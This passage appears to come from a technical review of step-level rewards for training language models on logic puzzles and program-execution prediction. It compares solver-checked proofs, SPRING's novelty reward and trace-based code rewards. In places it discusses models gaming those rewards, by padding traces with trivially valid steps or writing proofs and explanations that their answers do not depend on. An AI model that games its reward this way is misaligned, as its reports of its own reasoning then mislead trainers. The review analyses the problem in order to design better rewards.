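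Zhang, Neubig and Yue have released their code and data, so other researchers could measure answer accuracy separately. They could also train with the mixed reward on problems with 17 to 20 operations, since the published comparison of rewards used only problems with 11 to 14. Reinforcement learning made little progress on the longer problems in the original experiments. Step rewards should help most there, because when two traces both end in wrong answers, process accuracy can still distinguish one with twelve correct quantities from one with three.

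## Formal logic: rewarding steps that a solver has proved

Scoring a trace against the generator's own graph penalises correct steps that the generator would have written differently. Formal logic avoids this problem because a program called a solver can decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises, however the proof is organised. Several groups used solvers in 2026 to reward language models for individual deductions, and they report gains over outcome rewards. Liu, Dhole and colleagues had earlier tried many process rewards on deduction problems and found none that worked (*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, 2025).

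### The datasets and their proofs

Logic datasets differ in how much they record about proofs. RuleTaker contains generated facts and rules in simple English, with questions about what follows from them, and ProofWriter adds a proof for each answer. PrOntoQA is also generated, and a program can recover the proofs from the structure of its problems. People wrote the problems in FOLIO, so its language is more varied, but it has no reference proofs. ProverQA uses a theorem prover to generate problems and proofs at three levels of difficulty. GraphLI, by Liu, Dhole and colleagues, builds problems by chaining standard rules of inference, and breaks the chain in about half of them so that the conclusion no longer follows.

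| Dataset | Origin | Reference proof | Size and depth in the experiments below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Generated | Yes | 2,000 test problems, up to 7 inferences |
| FOLIO | Written by people | No | 51 test problems |
| ProverQA | Generated with a prover | Yes | 681 test problems |
| GraphLI | Generated | Yes | 5,316 training and 300 test problems, 15 inferences |
| LogiNumSynth | Generated | Yes | Any number, at any chosen depth |

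Whether a dataset accepts more than one proof depends on whether proofs are scored by a solver or by comparison with a reference proof. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compromises by comparing a model's steps with the reference but also accepting different steps that lead to the right answer.

Their generator combines logic with arithmetic. It starts from a question, such as how cold Dave is on a numerical scale, and creates a rule that would answer it. Then it creates facts that would trigger the rule, or further rules that would produce those facts, until it reaches the chosen depth. Finally, it adds irrelevant facts and rules, and works forwards from the relevant facts, applying the relevant rules to obtain the reference steps.

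On the hardest of the four main test sets, GPT5-mini answered 94.4% of the problems correctly but scored only 79.7% on its steps. GPT-4o scored 38.8% on answers and 5.1% on steps. In some of the correct answers, the model misapplied a rule but happened to get the right intermediate result. In others, it made an arithmetic error that didn't change the answer, such as miscalculating the smaller of two numbers when the answer was the larger. In still others, it confused names or reversed a relationship between two people.

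The step scores probably exaggerate the problem, because they depend on the tested model summarising its reasoning at the end and on another model, Qwen3-8B, extracting the steps from its output. Phi4-mini-reasoning answered 65% of the easiest problems correctly but had a step score of 5%, which looks more like a failure to summarise than lucky guesses.

### How a solver checks a step

The following problem is adapted from an illustration in Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*.

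1. Every manager has access.
2. Every engineer has access.
3. Alex is an engineer.
4. Alex is not a manager.

A model asked whether Alex has access might conclude from premises 1 and 4 that Alex does not. This is the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because premise 1 doesn't rule out access for people who aren't managers. The valid step is to conclude from premises 2 and 3 that Alex does have access.

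To check a step, the solver takes the premises that the step cites, φ₁ to φₖ, adds the opposite of its conclusion c, and looks for a situation in which all of these statements are true:

$$\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_k \wedge \neg c$$

If no situation makes every statement in the set true, the set is unsatisfiable and the conclusion follows. For the valid step, the statements are that every engineer has access, that Alex is an engineer and that Alex has no access. These cannot all be true, so the step passes. For the fallacy, the statements are that every manager has access, that Alex is not a manager and that Alex has access. All three can be true together, so the step fails, and the solver can return that situation as a counterexample.

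The result depends on which premises the step cites. The step "Alex has access" would fail if it cited premises 1 and 4, even though its conclusion is true. The check is also meaningless if the premises contradict each other, because the set is then unsatisfiable whatever the conclusion is.

Solvers are very reliable at checking steps. Zhang and colleagues checked more than 30,000 model-written steps with two solvers, Z3 and cvc5, which gave the same result on every one. Isabelle, a proof assistant that works differently, settled all but two of the same steps, and its results always matched the solvers'.

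### PROOF-R1

Zhang and colleagues' method, PROOF-R1, rewards each step separately. The model first writes a free-form analysis and then a structured list of steps. Each step has an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it cites, one formal conclusion and the name of a rule. The last step selects an answer. A verifier then gives each step one of four rewards.

| Step | Cites | Reward | Reason |
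|---|---|---|---|
| No conclusion given | 2, 3 | 0 | Badly formed |
| Alex has no access | 1, 4 | 0.1 | Does not follow |
| Alex has access, by a rule not on the list | 2, 3 | 0.3 | Follows, but the rule check fails |
| Alex is an engineer | 3 | 0.3 | Follows, but only restates a premise |
| Alex has access, by implication elimination | 2, 3 | 1 | Passes every check |

Once the verifier accepts a conclusion, later steps can cite it as a premise. A step that cites a rejected conclusion fails, even if it follows from that conclusion, so a model cannot build a verified proof on a fallacy.

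The method then subtracts a running average of the rewards for steps that use the same rule, because some rules are harder to apply than others. It keeps this average between 0.3 and 0.7 and multiplies the difference by three. With an average of 0.5, the valid step gets +1.5 and the fallacy gets −1.2.

PROOF-R1 gives the outcome reward only to steps that support the final answer. It finds these steps by following the citations from the answer back to the premises. Suppose half of a group's responses are right, so a right answer is worth +1, and one right response contains both the fallacy and the valid step. Ordinary GRPO would give both steps +1. PROOF-R1 gives the valid step 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and leaves the fallacy at −1.2, because the citations don't lead from the answer back to it.

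Zhang and colleagues compare this with three other kinds of training on ProverQA: imitation of verified proofs, GRPO with a reward for the answer and the format, and PRoSFI, an earlier solver-based method that they reimplemented. PRoSFI scores the whole response. A right answer gets 1 if every step passes the solver and 0.3 if any step fails, and a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

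| Training | Right answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also pass the rule check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 47.0% | 66.4% | 19.9% |
| GRPO | 47.3% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| PRoSFI | 59.6% | 62.6% | 15.2% |
| PROOF-R1 | 62.8% | 70.2% | 41.2% |

PROOF-R1 gave 15 points more right answers than GRPO, but the share of valid steps rose by only two points. That share was 67.6% before any training. The large improvement was in the last column, which also requires the model to name a suitable rule, and PROOF-R1 was the only method that rewarded this directly. This model therefore mostly learned to label its deductions properly, and the gain in accuracy must come largely from something other than more valid steps.

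These rates are also per step. If 70% of steps were valid and errors were independent, only 17% of five-step proofs would be entirely valid. The true share is probably higher, because errors cluster within proofs: when a step is rejected, the steps that cite it fail too.

Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, already answered about 96% of the problems correctly. PROOF-R1 left its accuracy roughly unchanged, but 96.6% of the model's steps followed logically and 94.4% also passed the rule check, compared with 95.1% and 89.3% for the best other methods. At those rates, most of its proofs should be valid throughout.

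Zhang and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn and tested the results on ProverQA's hard problems.

| Training | Right answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Steps that follow, Qwen2.5-7B | Right answers, Qwen3-8B | Steps that follow, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step verification | 37.9% | 40.2% | 90.3% | 82.5% |
| No tracing of supporting steps | 41.4% | 44.2% | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| Full PROOF-R1 | 44.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% | 93.6% |

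Trained with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B answered 23.5% of the same problems correctly. Directing the outcome reward to the supporting steps, which requires no solver, therefore seems to account for 14 points of the 21-point gain, and verification for the other 7. But this GRPO baseline was weak, since it did worse than imitation (30.8%). A better-tuned one might have closed part of the gap.

Models trained on ProverQA also improved on other datasets.

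| Model and test | Right answers, before → after | Steps that follow, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on FOLIO | 88.9% → 90.9% | 64.5% → 82.6% |
| Qwen3-8B on ProofWriter | 80.9% → 94.9% | 77.1% → 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on FOLIO | 49.7% → 62.8% | 69.0% → 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ProofWriter | 48.7% → 67.3% | 66.4% → 73.0% |

Qwen3-8B gets three more right answers on FOLIO, out of 153 responses. The gain in valid steps is much larger and extends to rules that ProverQA does not contain, such as concluding from one example that something exists, which is good evidence that the model learned more than the generator's patterns. But the transfer tests cover only the original models and those trained by imitation, not those trained with GRPO, so they don't show whether a process reward transfers better than an outcome reward.

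### Why validity is not enough

A model rewarded for every valid step could pad its trace with useless ones, such as "Alex is a manager or Alex is not a manager", or "Alex is an engineer" in a problem that already states it. PROOF-R1 withholds full reward from tautologies, restated premises and repeated conclusions. A model can still combine premises 3 and 4 into "Alex is an engineer and not a manager", which correctly applies a rule on the list but doesn't help answer the question. Qwen2.5-7B does not seem to have exploited this, since its responses averaged 355 tokens after PROOF-R1 training, almost the same as before, while GRPO lengthened them to 836.

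In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a step only if it makes progress. Their method, SPRING, trains models on puzzles and separates a puzzle's premises, such as its clues, from its background constraints, such as the rule that no two people share a house. The solver then classifies each step.

- A **valid** step follows from the premises and constraints together and is consistent with them.
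- A **tautological** step follows from the constraints alone.
- A **novel** step is valid, is not tautological, does not repeat a premise and does not follow from the earlier steps and the constraints alone.
- A **contradictory** step is inconsistent with the premises, the constraints or the earlier accepted steps.

If a model writes "Alex has access", the step is novel. If it then writes "Alex has access or is a manager", the step is valid but not novel, because the previous step already implies it. Every valid deduction follows from the premises, so a definition based only on that criterion could not distinguish the two steps.

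This definition of a novel deduction has gaps. "Alex is an engineer and not a manager" counts as novel because it matches no single premise, even if it only joins two of them. SPRING tests each step against all the premises, whereas PROOF-R1 tests it against the ones the model cites. Under SPRING, a model could write that Alex has access because managers do and Alex isn't one, and the formal part of the step would pass if the full set of premises implies that conclusion. This matters most in puzzles with a single solution, such as the ones in ZebraLogic, where clues determine who lives in which house and owns what. Every true statement about the solution follows from the clues, so a lucky guess about one person counts as a novel deduction.

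SPRING's reward has a base part and a process part:

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

$$r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}}$$

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,r_{\text{proc}}$$

The consistency term rewards steps that are compatible with the final answer. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a right answer with perfect steps receives a reward of 1.55, and a wrong answer with equally good steps receives 0.60. If the model's formal version of the premises contradicts itself, the process part is left out of the reward, so a right answer receives at most 0.85.

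Ali and colleagues compared SPRING with rewarding only the answer, and with a version of SPRING without the novelty term. The table shows the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles each model solved completely.

| Model | Best outcome-only reward | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
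| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

SPRING also beat the outcome-only rewards on two other sets of puzzles. It scored 5 to 7 points higher for most models on law-school admission questions, and 8 to 16 points higher on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its results varied by about one point or less across three runs, so these gains are much less likely to be noise than most of the gains in arithmetic.

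Without the novelty term, the process reward did worse than an outcome reward on three of the four models. Novelty is the only term in the formula that requires a step to be valid, so removing it also removes the reward for validity. The model is then rewarded only for not contradicting anything, which it can do without deducing much. The experiment therefore cannot show that novelty matters beyond validity, although Ali and colleagues take the result as evidence that it does.

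They examined the traces of the 4-billion-parameter model more closely.

| Reward | Puzzles solved | Steps in solved traces | Steps in failed traces | Contradictions per 100 steps in failed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRING | 73.7% | 22.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Without novelty | 61.4% | 35.2 | 49.1 | 6.8 |
| Without novelty or the contradiction penalty | 66.1% | 34.8 | 11.2 | 2.5 |

The novelty reward made successful traces about a third shorter, whereas padding would have made them longer. Oddly, the model that was penalised for contradictions but not rewarded for novelty contradicted itself most often. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty gives a model too little guidance about what to write instead.

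### How much the proof reward adds

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check complete proofs. For each question, the model writes three cases, one for yes and one for no, each with a proof, and one that the premises do not settle the question. In the example, Lean could accept a proof that Alex has access but should reject any proof of the opposite. Each case gets its own reward for reaching the right verdict, for agreeing with the final answer and, in the first two cases, for a proof that Lean accepts. Training applies that reward only to the text of the case that earned it.

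The full system scored 96.5% on average across six logic benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. The intermediate results show where the gains came from.

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions in ordinary language, no training | 80.7% |
| Questions with formal versions, no training | 90.0% |
| The same, trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| The same, trained with an outcome reward | 92.7% |
| The same, with separate rewards for each case | 93.7% |
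| The same, with up to three proof repairs at test time | 96.5% |

The largest gain came before any training, from giving the model a formal version of the question. In training, random rewards produced about 70% as much improvement as the outcome reward, so most of the outcome reward's improvement did not depend on rewarding correct answers. The process reward added one percentage point, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions.

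Another comparison attached the same case-by-case rewards to the wrong text. Swapping the rewards for the yes and no cases lowered accuracy to 72.8%. Spreading each reward over the whole response gave 90.8%, which is below the accuracy with the outcome reward alone. Misplacing step rewards can therefore lower accuracy by much more than placing them correctly raised it.

Chen and colleagues also compare their system, VeriLogic, with LogicReward, which uses a theorem prover to score steps and then trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. LogicReward averaged 94.7% with Qwen3-8B and 62.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, against 92.7% and 61.1% for GRPO. VeriLogic scored 96.5% with repairs at test time and 93.7% without them. The score without repairs is a point below LogicReward's 94.7%, so the comparison does not favour VeriLogic's training method.

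### Process rewards that failed

Liu, Dhole and colleagues trained three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on GraphLI and GraphLA, a similar dataset in which each step solves an equation about the price of a dish. Half the questions in each dataset have no derivable answer. With an outcome reward, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every GraphLA question, which is correct for half of them. On GraphLI, where the answer is yes or no, accuracy after GRPO ranged from 50% to 78%.

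A process reward ought to help under these conditions, since the outcome reward gives the model little to learn from. The researchers therefore tried many designs. They divided traces into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and also tried weighted mixtures of the two rewards. They scored steps with a language model acting as judge, with rules that matched intermediate values against the known ones, or with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models on either dataset. Liu, Dhole and colleagues add that any plausible reward was specific to one task, whereas they wanted a general method.

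The paper describes these attempts in a short appendix without accuracy figures, so we can't tell whether the rewards did nothing, did harm or led to reward hacking. But the search was so broad that the failure is hard to attribute to one bad choice. Researchers often leave such failures unpublished, so the published successes may make these rewards look more effective than they are.

The rewards that failed differ from the solver-based ones in what they measure.

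| Method | What earns the process reward | Text it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| PROOF-R1 | The cited premises imply the conclusion, by a named rule | That step |
| PRoSFI | The answer is right and every step passes the solver | Whole response |
| SPRING | The premises imply the step and earlier steps do not | Whole response |
| VeriLogic | The verdict is right and Lean accepts the proof | That case |
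| Liu, Dhole and colleagues | A judge model approves, a value matches, or entropy meets a rule of thumb | Reasoning text, in several arrangements |

A judge model can be wrong, and entropy measures confidence rather than correctness. Value matching is exact, but it is a form of reference matching. It also suits the equations in GraphLA better than GraphLI, where the steps have no numerical values. None of the designs in the appendix used a solver to check individual deductions. However, the paper's training details mention "logic-implication verification" as part of the reward without explaining it, so the reward may have included some logical check.

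The models' starting points also differed. Two-thirds of Qwen2.5-7B's steps were valid before PROOF-R1 training began, and it had already been trained on the format. On GraphLI problems with 15 inferences each, Liu, Dhole and colleagues' models did no better than chance with prompting alone, so they may have produced few good steps for a reward to reinforce. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference in results, because Qwen3-1.7B appears in both studies and improved greatly with SPRING.

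Liu, Dhole and colleagues succeeded when they added the reference trace to each group of responses, as if the model had written it. This guarantees at least one success per group, and it raised GraphLI accuracy to 78% to 86%. Training on easier problems first worked even better, reaching 87% to 91%. Ran-Milo and colleagues had found the same advantage of easy problems with a pure outcome reward. The correct steps were therefore useful in this experiment as something to imitate, although nobody managed to turn them into a useful score.

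Rewarding overlap with a reference proof has worked elsewhere. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to write ProofWriter proofs as graphs. They rewarded each proof for how much it overlapped with the reference proof, both in the facts it used and in the links between them. The models reproduced the reference proof on 61% of problems, compared with 48% after imitation alone. As in the arithmetic experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, the test measured nearly the same thing as the training reward. On arithmetic problems, where the models were tested on their answers, removing the overlap reward made almost no difference (43.9% with it and 44.0% without).

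### Whether the model uses its proof

A proof can pass the solver even if the model did not use it to reach its answer. In PROOF-R1, the model writes a free-form analysis before the checked list, and neither reward applies to that analysis. The model could choose an answer in the analysis and then write a proof to fit it.

Senatorov and colleagues had models write a graph and then an answer, to test whether the answer causally depended on the graph. They counted a response as a success only if the answer matched the graph and the model's new answer matched the graph after they edited it. On ProofWriter, the success rate was 52% after reinforcement learning and 49% after imitation. ProofWriter answers are true or false, so a model that ignored the graph would pass both tests by chance about a quarter of the time.

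Their clearest example of a model not using its trace comes from arithmetic. They took GSM8K problems, changed the meaning of the four operators and stated the new definitions in the prompt. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result under the new definitions on 44% of problems, but its final answers were right on only 0.2%. On 42% of problems, its final answer matched the original GSM8K answer, which it had presumably memorised. Training had rewarded agreement between the answer and the graph, but if all the sampled responses to a problem gave the memorised answer, GRPO would have had no better response to reinforce.

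### Translating sentences into formulas

A solver checks formulas, so its verdict on a sentence is reliable only if the sentence was translated correctly. Suppose the first premise had been "Only managers have access". The correct formula says that anyone with access is a manager, which makes "Alex is not a manager, so Alex has no access" a valid step. If the translator instead writes that every manager has access, the solver rejects this valid step. The reverse mistake, translating "every manager has access" as "only managers have access", makes the solver accept the original fallacy. A solver can't detect either mistake, because both formulas are grammatical and consistent.

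The methods handle translation between English and formal logic differently. PROOF-R1 supplies every premise in both forms, and its guarantee that a verified proof is sound assumes that the two match. The model must still write its conclusions as formulas, but for both it and the models compared with it, only about 2% of steps were unreadable to the solver or cited something that did not exist. These experiments therefore show what a process reward can do once the translation is done.

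In SPRING, the model translates the clues, and the solver checks the model's steps against that translation. The method also checks that the translated clues are consistent and have exactly one solution, but a wrong translation can pass both tests. A model could therefore receive process reward for deductions about a slightly different puzzle from the one it was given. The larger reward for the right answer discourages this, because a different puzzle will usually have a different solution.

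Translation is difficult for models of this size. Ali and colleagues also tested Logic-LM, in which a model translates the whole problem and a solver finds the answer. The solver should solve any ZebraLogic puzzle that is translated correctly, but the four models solved only 13% to 23% this way. VeriLogic used generative AI to write its Lean versions. Lean accepted 58% of them at the first attempt and 99.6% after several rounds of repair guided by its error messages. But Lean checks whether a statement is well formed, so it would accept either reading of "Only managers have access".

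Chen and colleagues also kept only the problems whose formal versions passed, which removes those hardest to express in logic. Formal logic therefore gives an exact check of any step, but only after someone has decided what the sentences mean.

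## Program execution: rewarding correct intermediate states

Programs avoid the translation problem of formal logic because the programming language defines what each line does. When Python runs a program, a debugging tool can record each line as it runs and the values of the variables afterwards. This record is the reference trace. If the program uses no randomness and reads nothing beyond its input, the input determines the whole trace, so there is no alternative order of steps that reference matching could wrongly penalise.

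Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, uses this five-line function as an example in a prompt:

```
1  def f(a, b):
2      y = a
3      for i in range(b):
4          y += y * i
5      return y
```

Line 3 counts i from 0 up to b − 1, and line 4 adds y × i to y. Running f(1, 3) takes ten steps.

| Step | Line that runs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a = 1, b = 3 |
| 2 | 2 | y = 1 |
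| 3 | 3 | i = 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Nothing (y = 1 + 1 × 0 = 1) |
| 5 | 3 | i = 1 |
| 6 | 4 | y = 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
| 7 | 3 | i = 2 |
| 8 | 4 | y = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 |
| 9 | 3 | Nothing (the loop ends) |
| 10 | 5 | The function returns 6 |

A model that wrongly starts the loop at i = 1 also gets 6, because the pass with i = 0 changes nothing. Comparing the model's intermediate states with the recorded ones can reveal this mistake, which an outcome reward can't detect.

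The idea of having models write out such steps goes back to Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021). In *Show Your Work*, they trained models to use a "scratchpad" for tasks ranging from long addition to running programs, and found large improvements. Two projects from 2026 go further by rewarding the model for each correct intermediate state.

### ExecVerify: questions about the trace

*ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) turns execution traces into questions with one correct answer. A language model wrote Python functions for each built-in data type and method, from single calls to nested loops. The researchers ran the functions on several inputs and kept the cases that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at most three times in ten, which left 119,358 examples.

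Control-flow questions ask which line runs next, and data-flow questions ask for a variable's new value and type. For the loop above, a data-flow question could ask for y after line 4 runs for the second time (2, an integer). The model answers up to ten such questions in the same response as the final output. The reward is

$$R = 2\left((1-\alpha)R_{\text{out}} + \alpha R_{\text{white}}\right)$$

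where R_out is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and R_white is the share of the questions answered correctly. With α = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, a correct output with every question wrong earns 1 out of 2, the same as a wrong output with every question right.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct trained in three stages. It first imitated a stronger model's solutions on 30,000 examples, then trained with GRPO on another 30,000. In half of these, it predicted the output and answered the questions. In the other half, it had to find an input that produces a given output, with a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure. This half had no questions because several inputs may work. In the final stage, the model trained to write code that passes tests.

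The table compares models after the second stage. The output-only model had the same first stage and the same number of reinforcement learning examples. CRUXEval consists of short Python functions, LiveCodeBench draws on programming competitions, and REval contains questions about individual moments in a program's execution.

| Test | Original model | Output-only reward | Reward for output and steps |
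|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, predict the output | 61.0% | 83.5% | 85.6% |
| CRUXEval, find an input | 66.0% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, predict the output | 58.0% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| REval, whether a line runs | 78.6% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| REval, variable values | 51.7% | 67.2% | 74.5% |
| REval, next line | 49.7% | 51.4% | 73.0% |
| REval, predict the output | 60.3% | 82.3% | 83.2% |
| Average | 60.8% | 76.3% | 80.8% |

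The step reward raised the average score by 4.5 points, putting it above the 77.9% scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But more than 90% of that gain came from the two REval tests that use the same kinds of question as the reward. Output prediction improved by one or two points, and performance on finding inputs got worse.

Tang and colleagues also trained models to answer both kinds of question but rewarded only one kind. Rewarding next-line answers raised next-line accuracy to 74.7%, while accuracy on variable values was 68.8%, hardly better than with the output-only reward. Rewarding answers about values gave 75.7% on values and only 54.6% on next lines. The model learned the two skills largely separately, even though simulating a run requires both.

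The questions can also reveal part of the answer. For example, asking what follows line 9 the first time it runs reveals that line 9 runs, which may be the hardest thing to work out in a program with many branches.

### StepCodeReasoner: predicting print statements

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the intermediate states part of the program's output. GPT-4o inserts print statements, called anchors, after important assignments and before the function returns. It puts none inside loops, to keep traces short, and the researchers drop programs that print more than ten lines. In the example function, anchors would probably print y after line 2 and again after the loop, then the return value.

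For each anchor, the model writes a passage of reasoning and then the line it expects the program to print. It starts by imitating such traces and then trains with a modified form of GRPO. Every predicted line gets a reward r of 1 if it matches the real one and 0 otherwise. The advantage of anchor i out of n is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{group}} + 0.3\, r_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{n} r_j\right)$$

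The first term compares the model's responses at the same anchor, using GRPO's usual formula. The second gives a correct prediction more credit when later predictions in the same response are also correct. For the last anchor, the sum over later predictions counts as zero. If two of five responses get the second of three anchors right, each of those two has a group advantage of +1.22. One that also gets the third anchor right gets a total of +1.82, and one that doesn't gets +1.52. The three wrong responses get −0.82.

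Wang and colleagues intend the second term to reward steps that help later ones, but the formula measures only whether the later steps are correct. Those later steps may not depend on the earlier one. In one of the paper's examples, the function changes the case of one string and then extracts part of a different string.

The main baseline in the next table is CodeReasoner, an earlier system trained with an outcome reward. The CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench scores here are averages of the scores for output prediction and input finding.

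| Model | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | REval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| CodeReasoner, 7B | 86.0% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| CodeReasoner, 14B | 89.0% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| StepCodeReasoner, 7B | 91.1% | 86.5% | 82.9% |
| StepCodeReasoner, 7B, without anchors | 84.8% | 77.0% | not given |

In the last row, where the test programs have no anchors, StepCodeReasoner does slightly worse than the CodeReasoner model of the same size. Wang and colleagues take its score as a sign that it has internalised how programs run. But its whole advantage over that baseline depends on writing out the intermediate states during the test, which takes about 50% more tokens. The model therefore probably uses the states it writes, although it may also do worse without them because it had hardly practised answering that way.

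Comparing the step reward with an output-only reward, after the same imitation stage, isolates its effect better. On REval, the step reward raised accuracy on variable values from 69.1% to 82.3%, on next lines from 53.2% to 63.1% and on outputs from 80.1% to 91.8%. The gain on outputs is much larger than ExecVerify's. The size of the gain on CRUXEval outputs is unclear, because the paper reports 91.6% accuracy with step rewards but gives the output-only model's accuracy as 88.0% in one place and 84.5% in another.

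### Right outputs with wrong states

Neither project reports how often a correct output came with a wrong intermediate state. But Wang and colleagues report the overall accuracy of states and of final answers on CRUXEval output prediction, which is enough to calculate a rough lower bound. Even if every state in the responses with wrong answers were wrong, the remaining wrong states would have to be in responses with right answers. The last column shows the result, assuming all programs have the same number of anchors.

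| Model | Correct states | Correct answers | Right answers with at least one wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.2% | 75.2% | at least 32% |
| CodeReasoner, 7B | 63.5% | 85.6% | at least 26% |
| Imitation, then output-only reward | 66.3% | 84.5% | at least 22% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% | at least 12% |

The first two models had not trained on this format, so some of their errors may be formatting errors. The last two rows are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that step rewards make such mismatches less common, but the true rates could be well above these minimums.

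The paper's own example shows a model reaching a correct answer through flawed reasoning, a possibility the paper states that step rewards effectively eliminate. The model has to predict six printed lines, gets the capitalisation of two strings wrong and carries both errors into the return value. It then gives the correct answer, which contradicts that return value. It earns 1.48 out of 2 because the reward scores the answer separately from the states. A program could easily check whether the answer equals the predicted return value, and penalising a mismatch would make it harder to earn full credit for an answer that ignores the trace.

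### Correct values beside a wrong explanation

Both rewards check predicted values and ignore the text in between. Suppose a model explains the example function by writing that the loop adds 1, 2 and 3 to get 6, and then predicts that y is 6 after the loop. The prediction is correct and earns full credit, but the explanation is wrong because the loop multiplies y by 1, 2 and 3. For f(1, 4), the model's explanation would give 10, while the function returns 24.

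Checking more states would catch this error, because under the model's explanation y would be 1, 3 and 6 after the three passes, but the real values are 1, 2 and 6. However, a model could write every correct value and still give a false reason for each one, or no reason at all.

Training on many programs should discourage false explanations if the model relies on its explanations to predict values, because false ones will eventually lead to wrong predictions. If the model works out the values in some other way, the reward does not depend on whether the explanations are true. These experiments cannot distinguish the two cases, because nobody edited the explanations to see whether the predictions changed.

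Wang and colleagues suggest that a PRM could judge the explanations. They also tested language models as judges of the predicted states, whose correct values the interpreter supplies. GPT-4o judged 72.6% of the states correctly and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 64.8%. The interpreter supplies no correct answer for explanations, which may well be harder to judge.

### Turning execution traces into prose

Another approach turns traces into training examples in ordinary language. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) ran Python programs for maths, science and logic problems and recorded each line executed and each variable changed. They then had Qwen3-32B rewrite about 15,000 traces as step-by-step solutions, prompting it to use the exact recorded values but write as if it had not seen the trace. The figures below are averages over seven tests, only one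 of which involves coding.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Raw traces | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| Solutions written without a trace | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| Traces rewritten as prose | 58.5% | 61.5% |

Training on raw traces hurt performance badly even though every step in them was correct. Jung and colleagues attribute this to how little the traces resemble natural-language reasoning. Training on the rewritten traces helped only slightly on tasks other than code, with an average gain over no training of just under two points for both models.

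Rewriting also introduced errors. OpenAI's o3 model checked 200 samples and found the intermediate reasoning correct in 91.5% of the rewritten traces, compared with 73.0% of the solutions written without a trace. Final answers were also correct more often in the rewritten set, at 98.3% compared with 87.3%, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from better steps.

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao et al., 2026) introduces MIMIC, a system that rewrites problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, as stories, such as one about an archivist arranging manuscript codes. MIMIC runs an accepted program on new inputs, records selected intermediate values and has a language model turn them into a solution to the story. The stories make models less likely to start writing code instead of reasoning about the case, which they did in 38.7% of responses to the original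 problems and 0.7% of responses to the stories.

Training Qwen3-8B on the stories with an outcome reward raised its average on general reasoning from 60.2% to 63.8% and on maths from 66.7% to 69.4%. The general average includes MIMIC's own test problems, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Without them, the general average rose by about two points.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with the share of recorded checkpoints that a response completes. This raised the general average to 65.2% and the maths average to 70.5%, while coding fell from 48.0% to 47.5%. Much of the improvement comes from a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of 60 competition problems on which the gain is two extra correct answers.

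The paper describes this reward as perfectly accurate, but a small language model, Qwen3-4B, decides how many checkpoints each response has completed. The model can make mistakes when it matches the program's exact values to the response's prose. This makes the reward closer to a PRM with access to a reference solution than to a step checker. It did better than two PRMs trained on maths, which had no reference solution and were judging unfamiliar kinds of problem.

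### How much of the trace to check

Recording more of a run catches more errors but makes the trace longer. With b = 100 instead of 3, the example function takes 204 steps, while StepCodeReasoner's anchors would still produce three lines.

Rahmani tested a Code World Model, which is at the detailed end of this range because it writes out each line executed and each change to the variables. The model correctly predicted 91.4% of outputs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In nearly half of the failures, it reached its 8,000-token limit before finishing the trace.

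Writing every state helped the model keep track over long runs. In one test, a program repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mostly because it copied the next command incorrectly. When Rahmani supplied each command and the model only had to update the values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 shuffles. Someone looking only at final answers would have concluded that the model could not keep track of the values.

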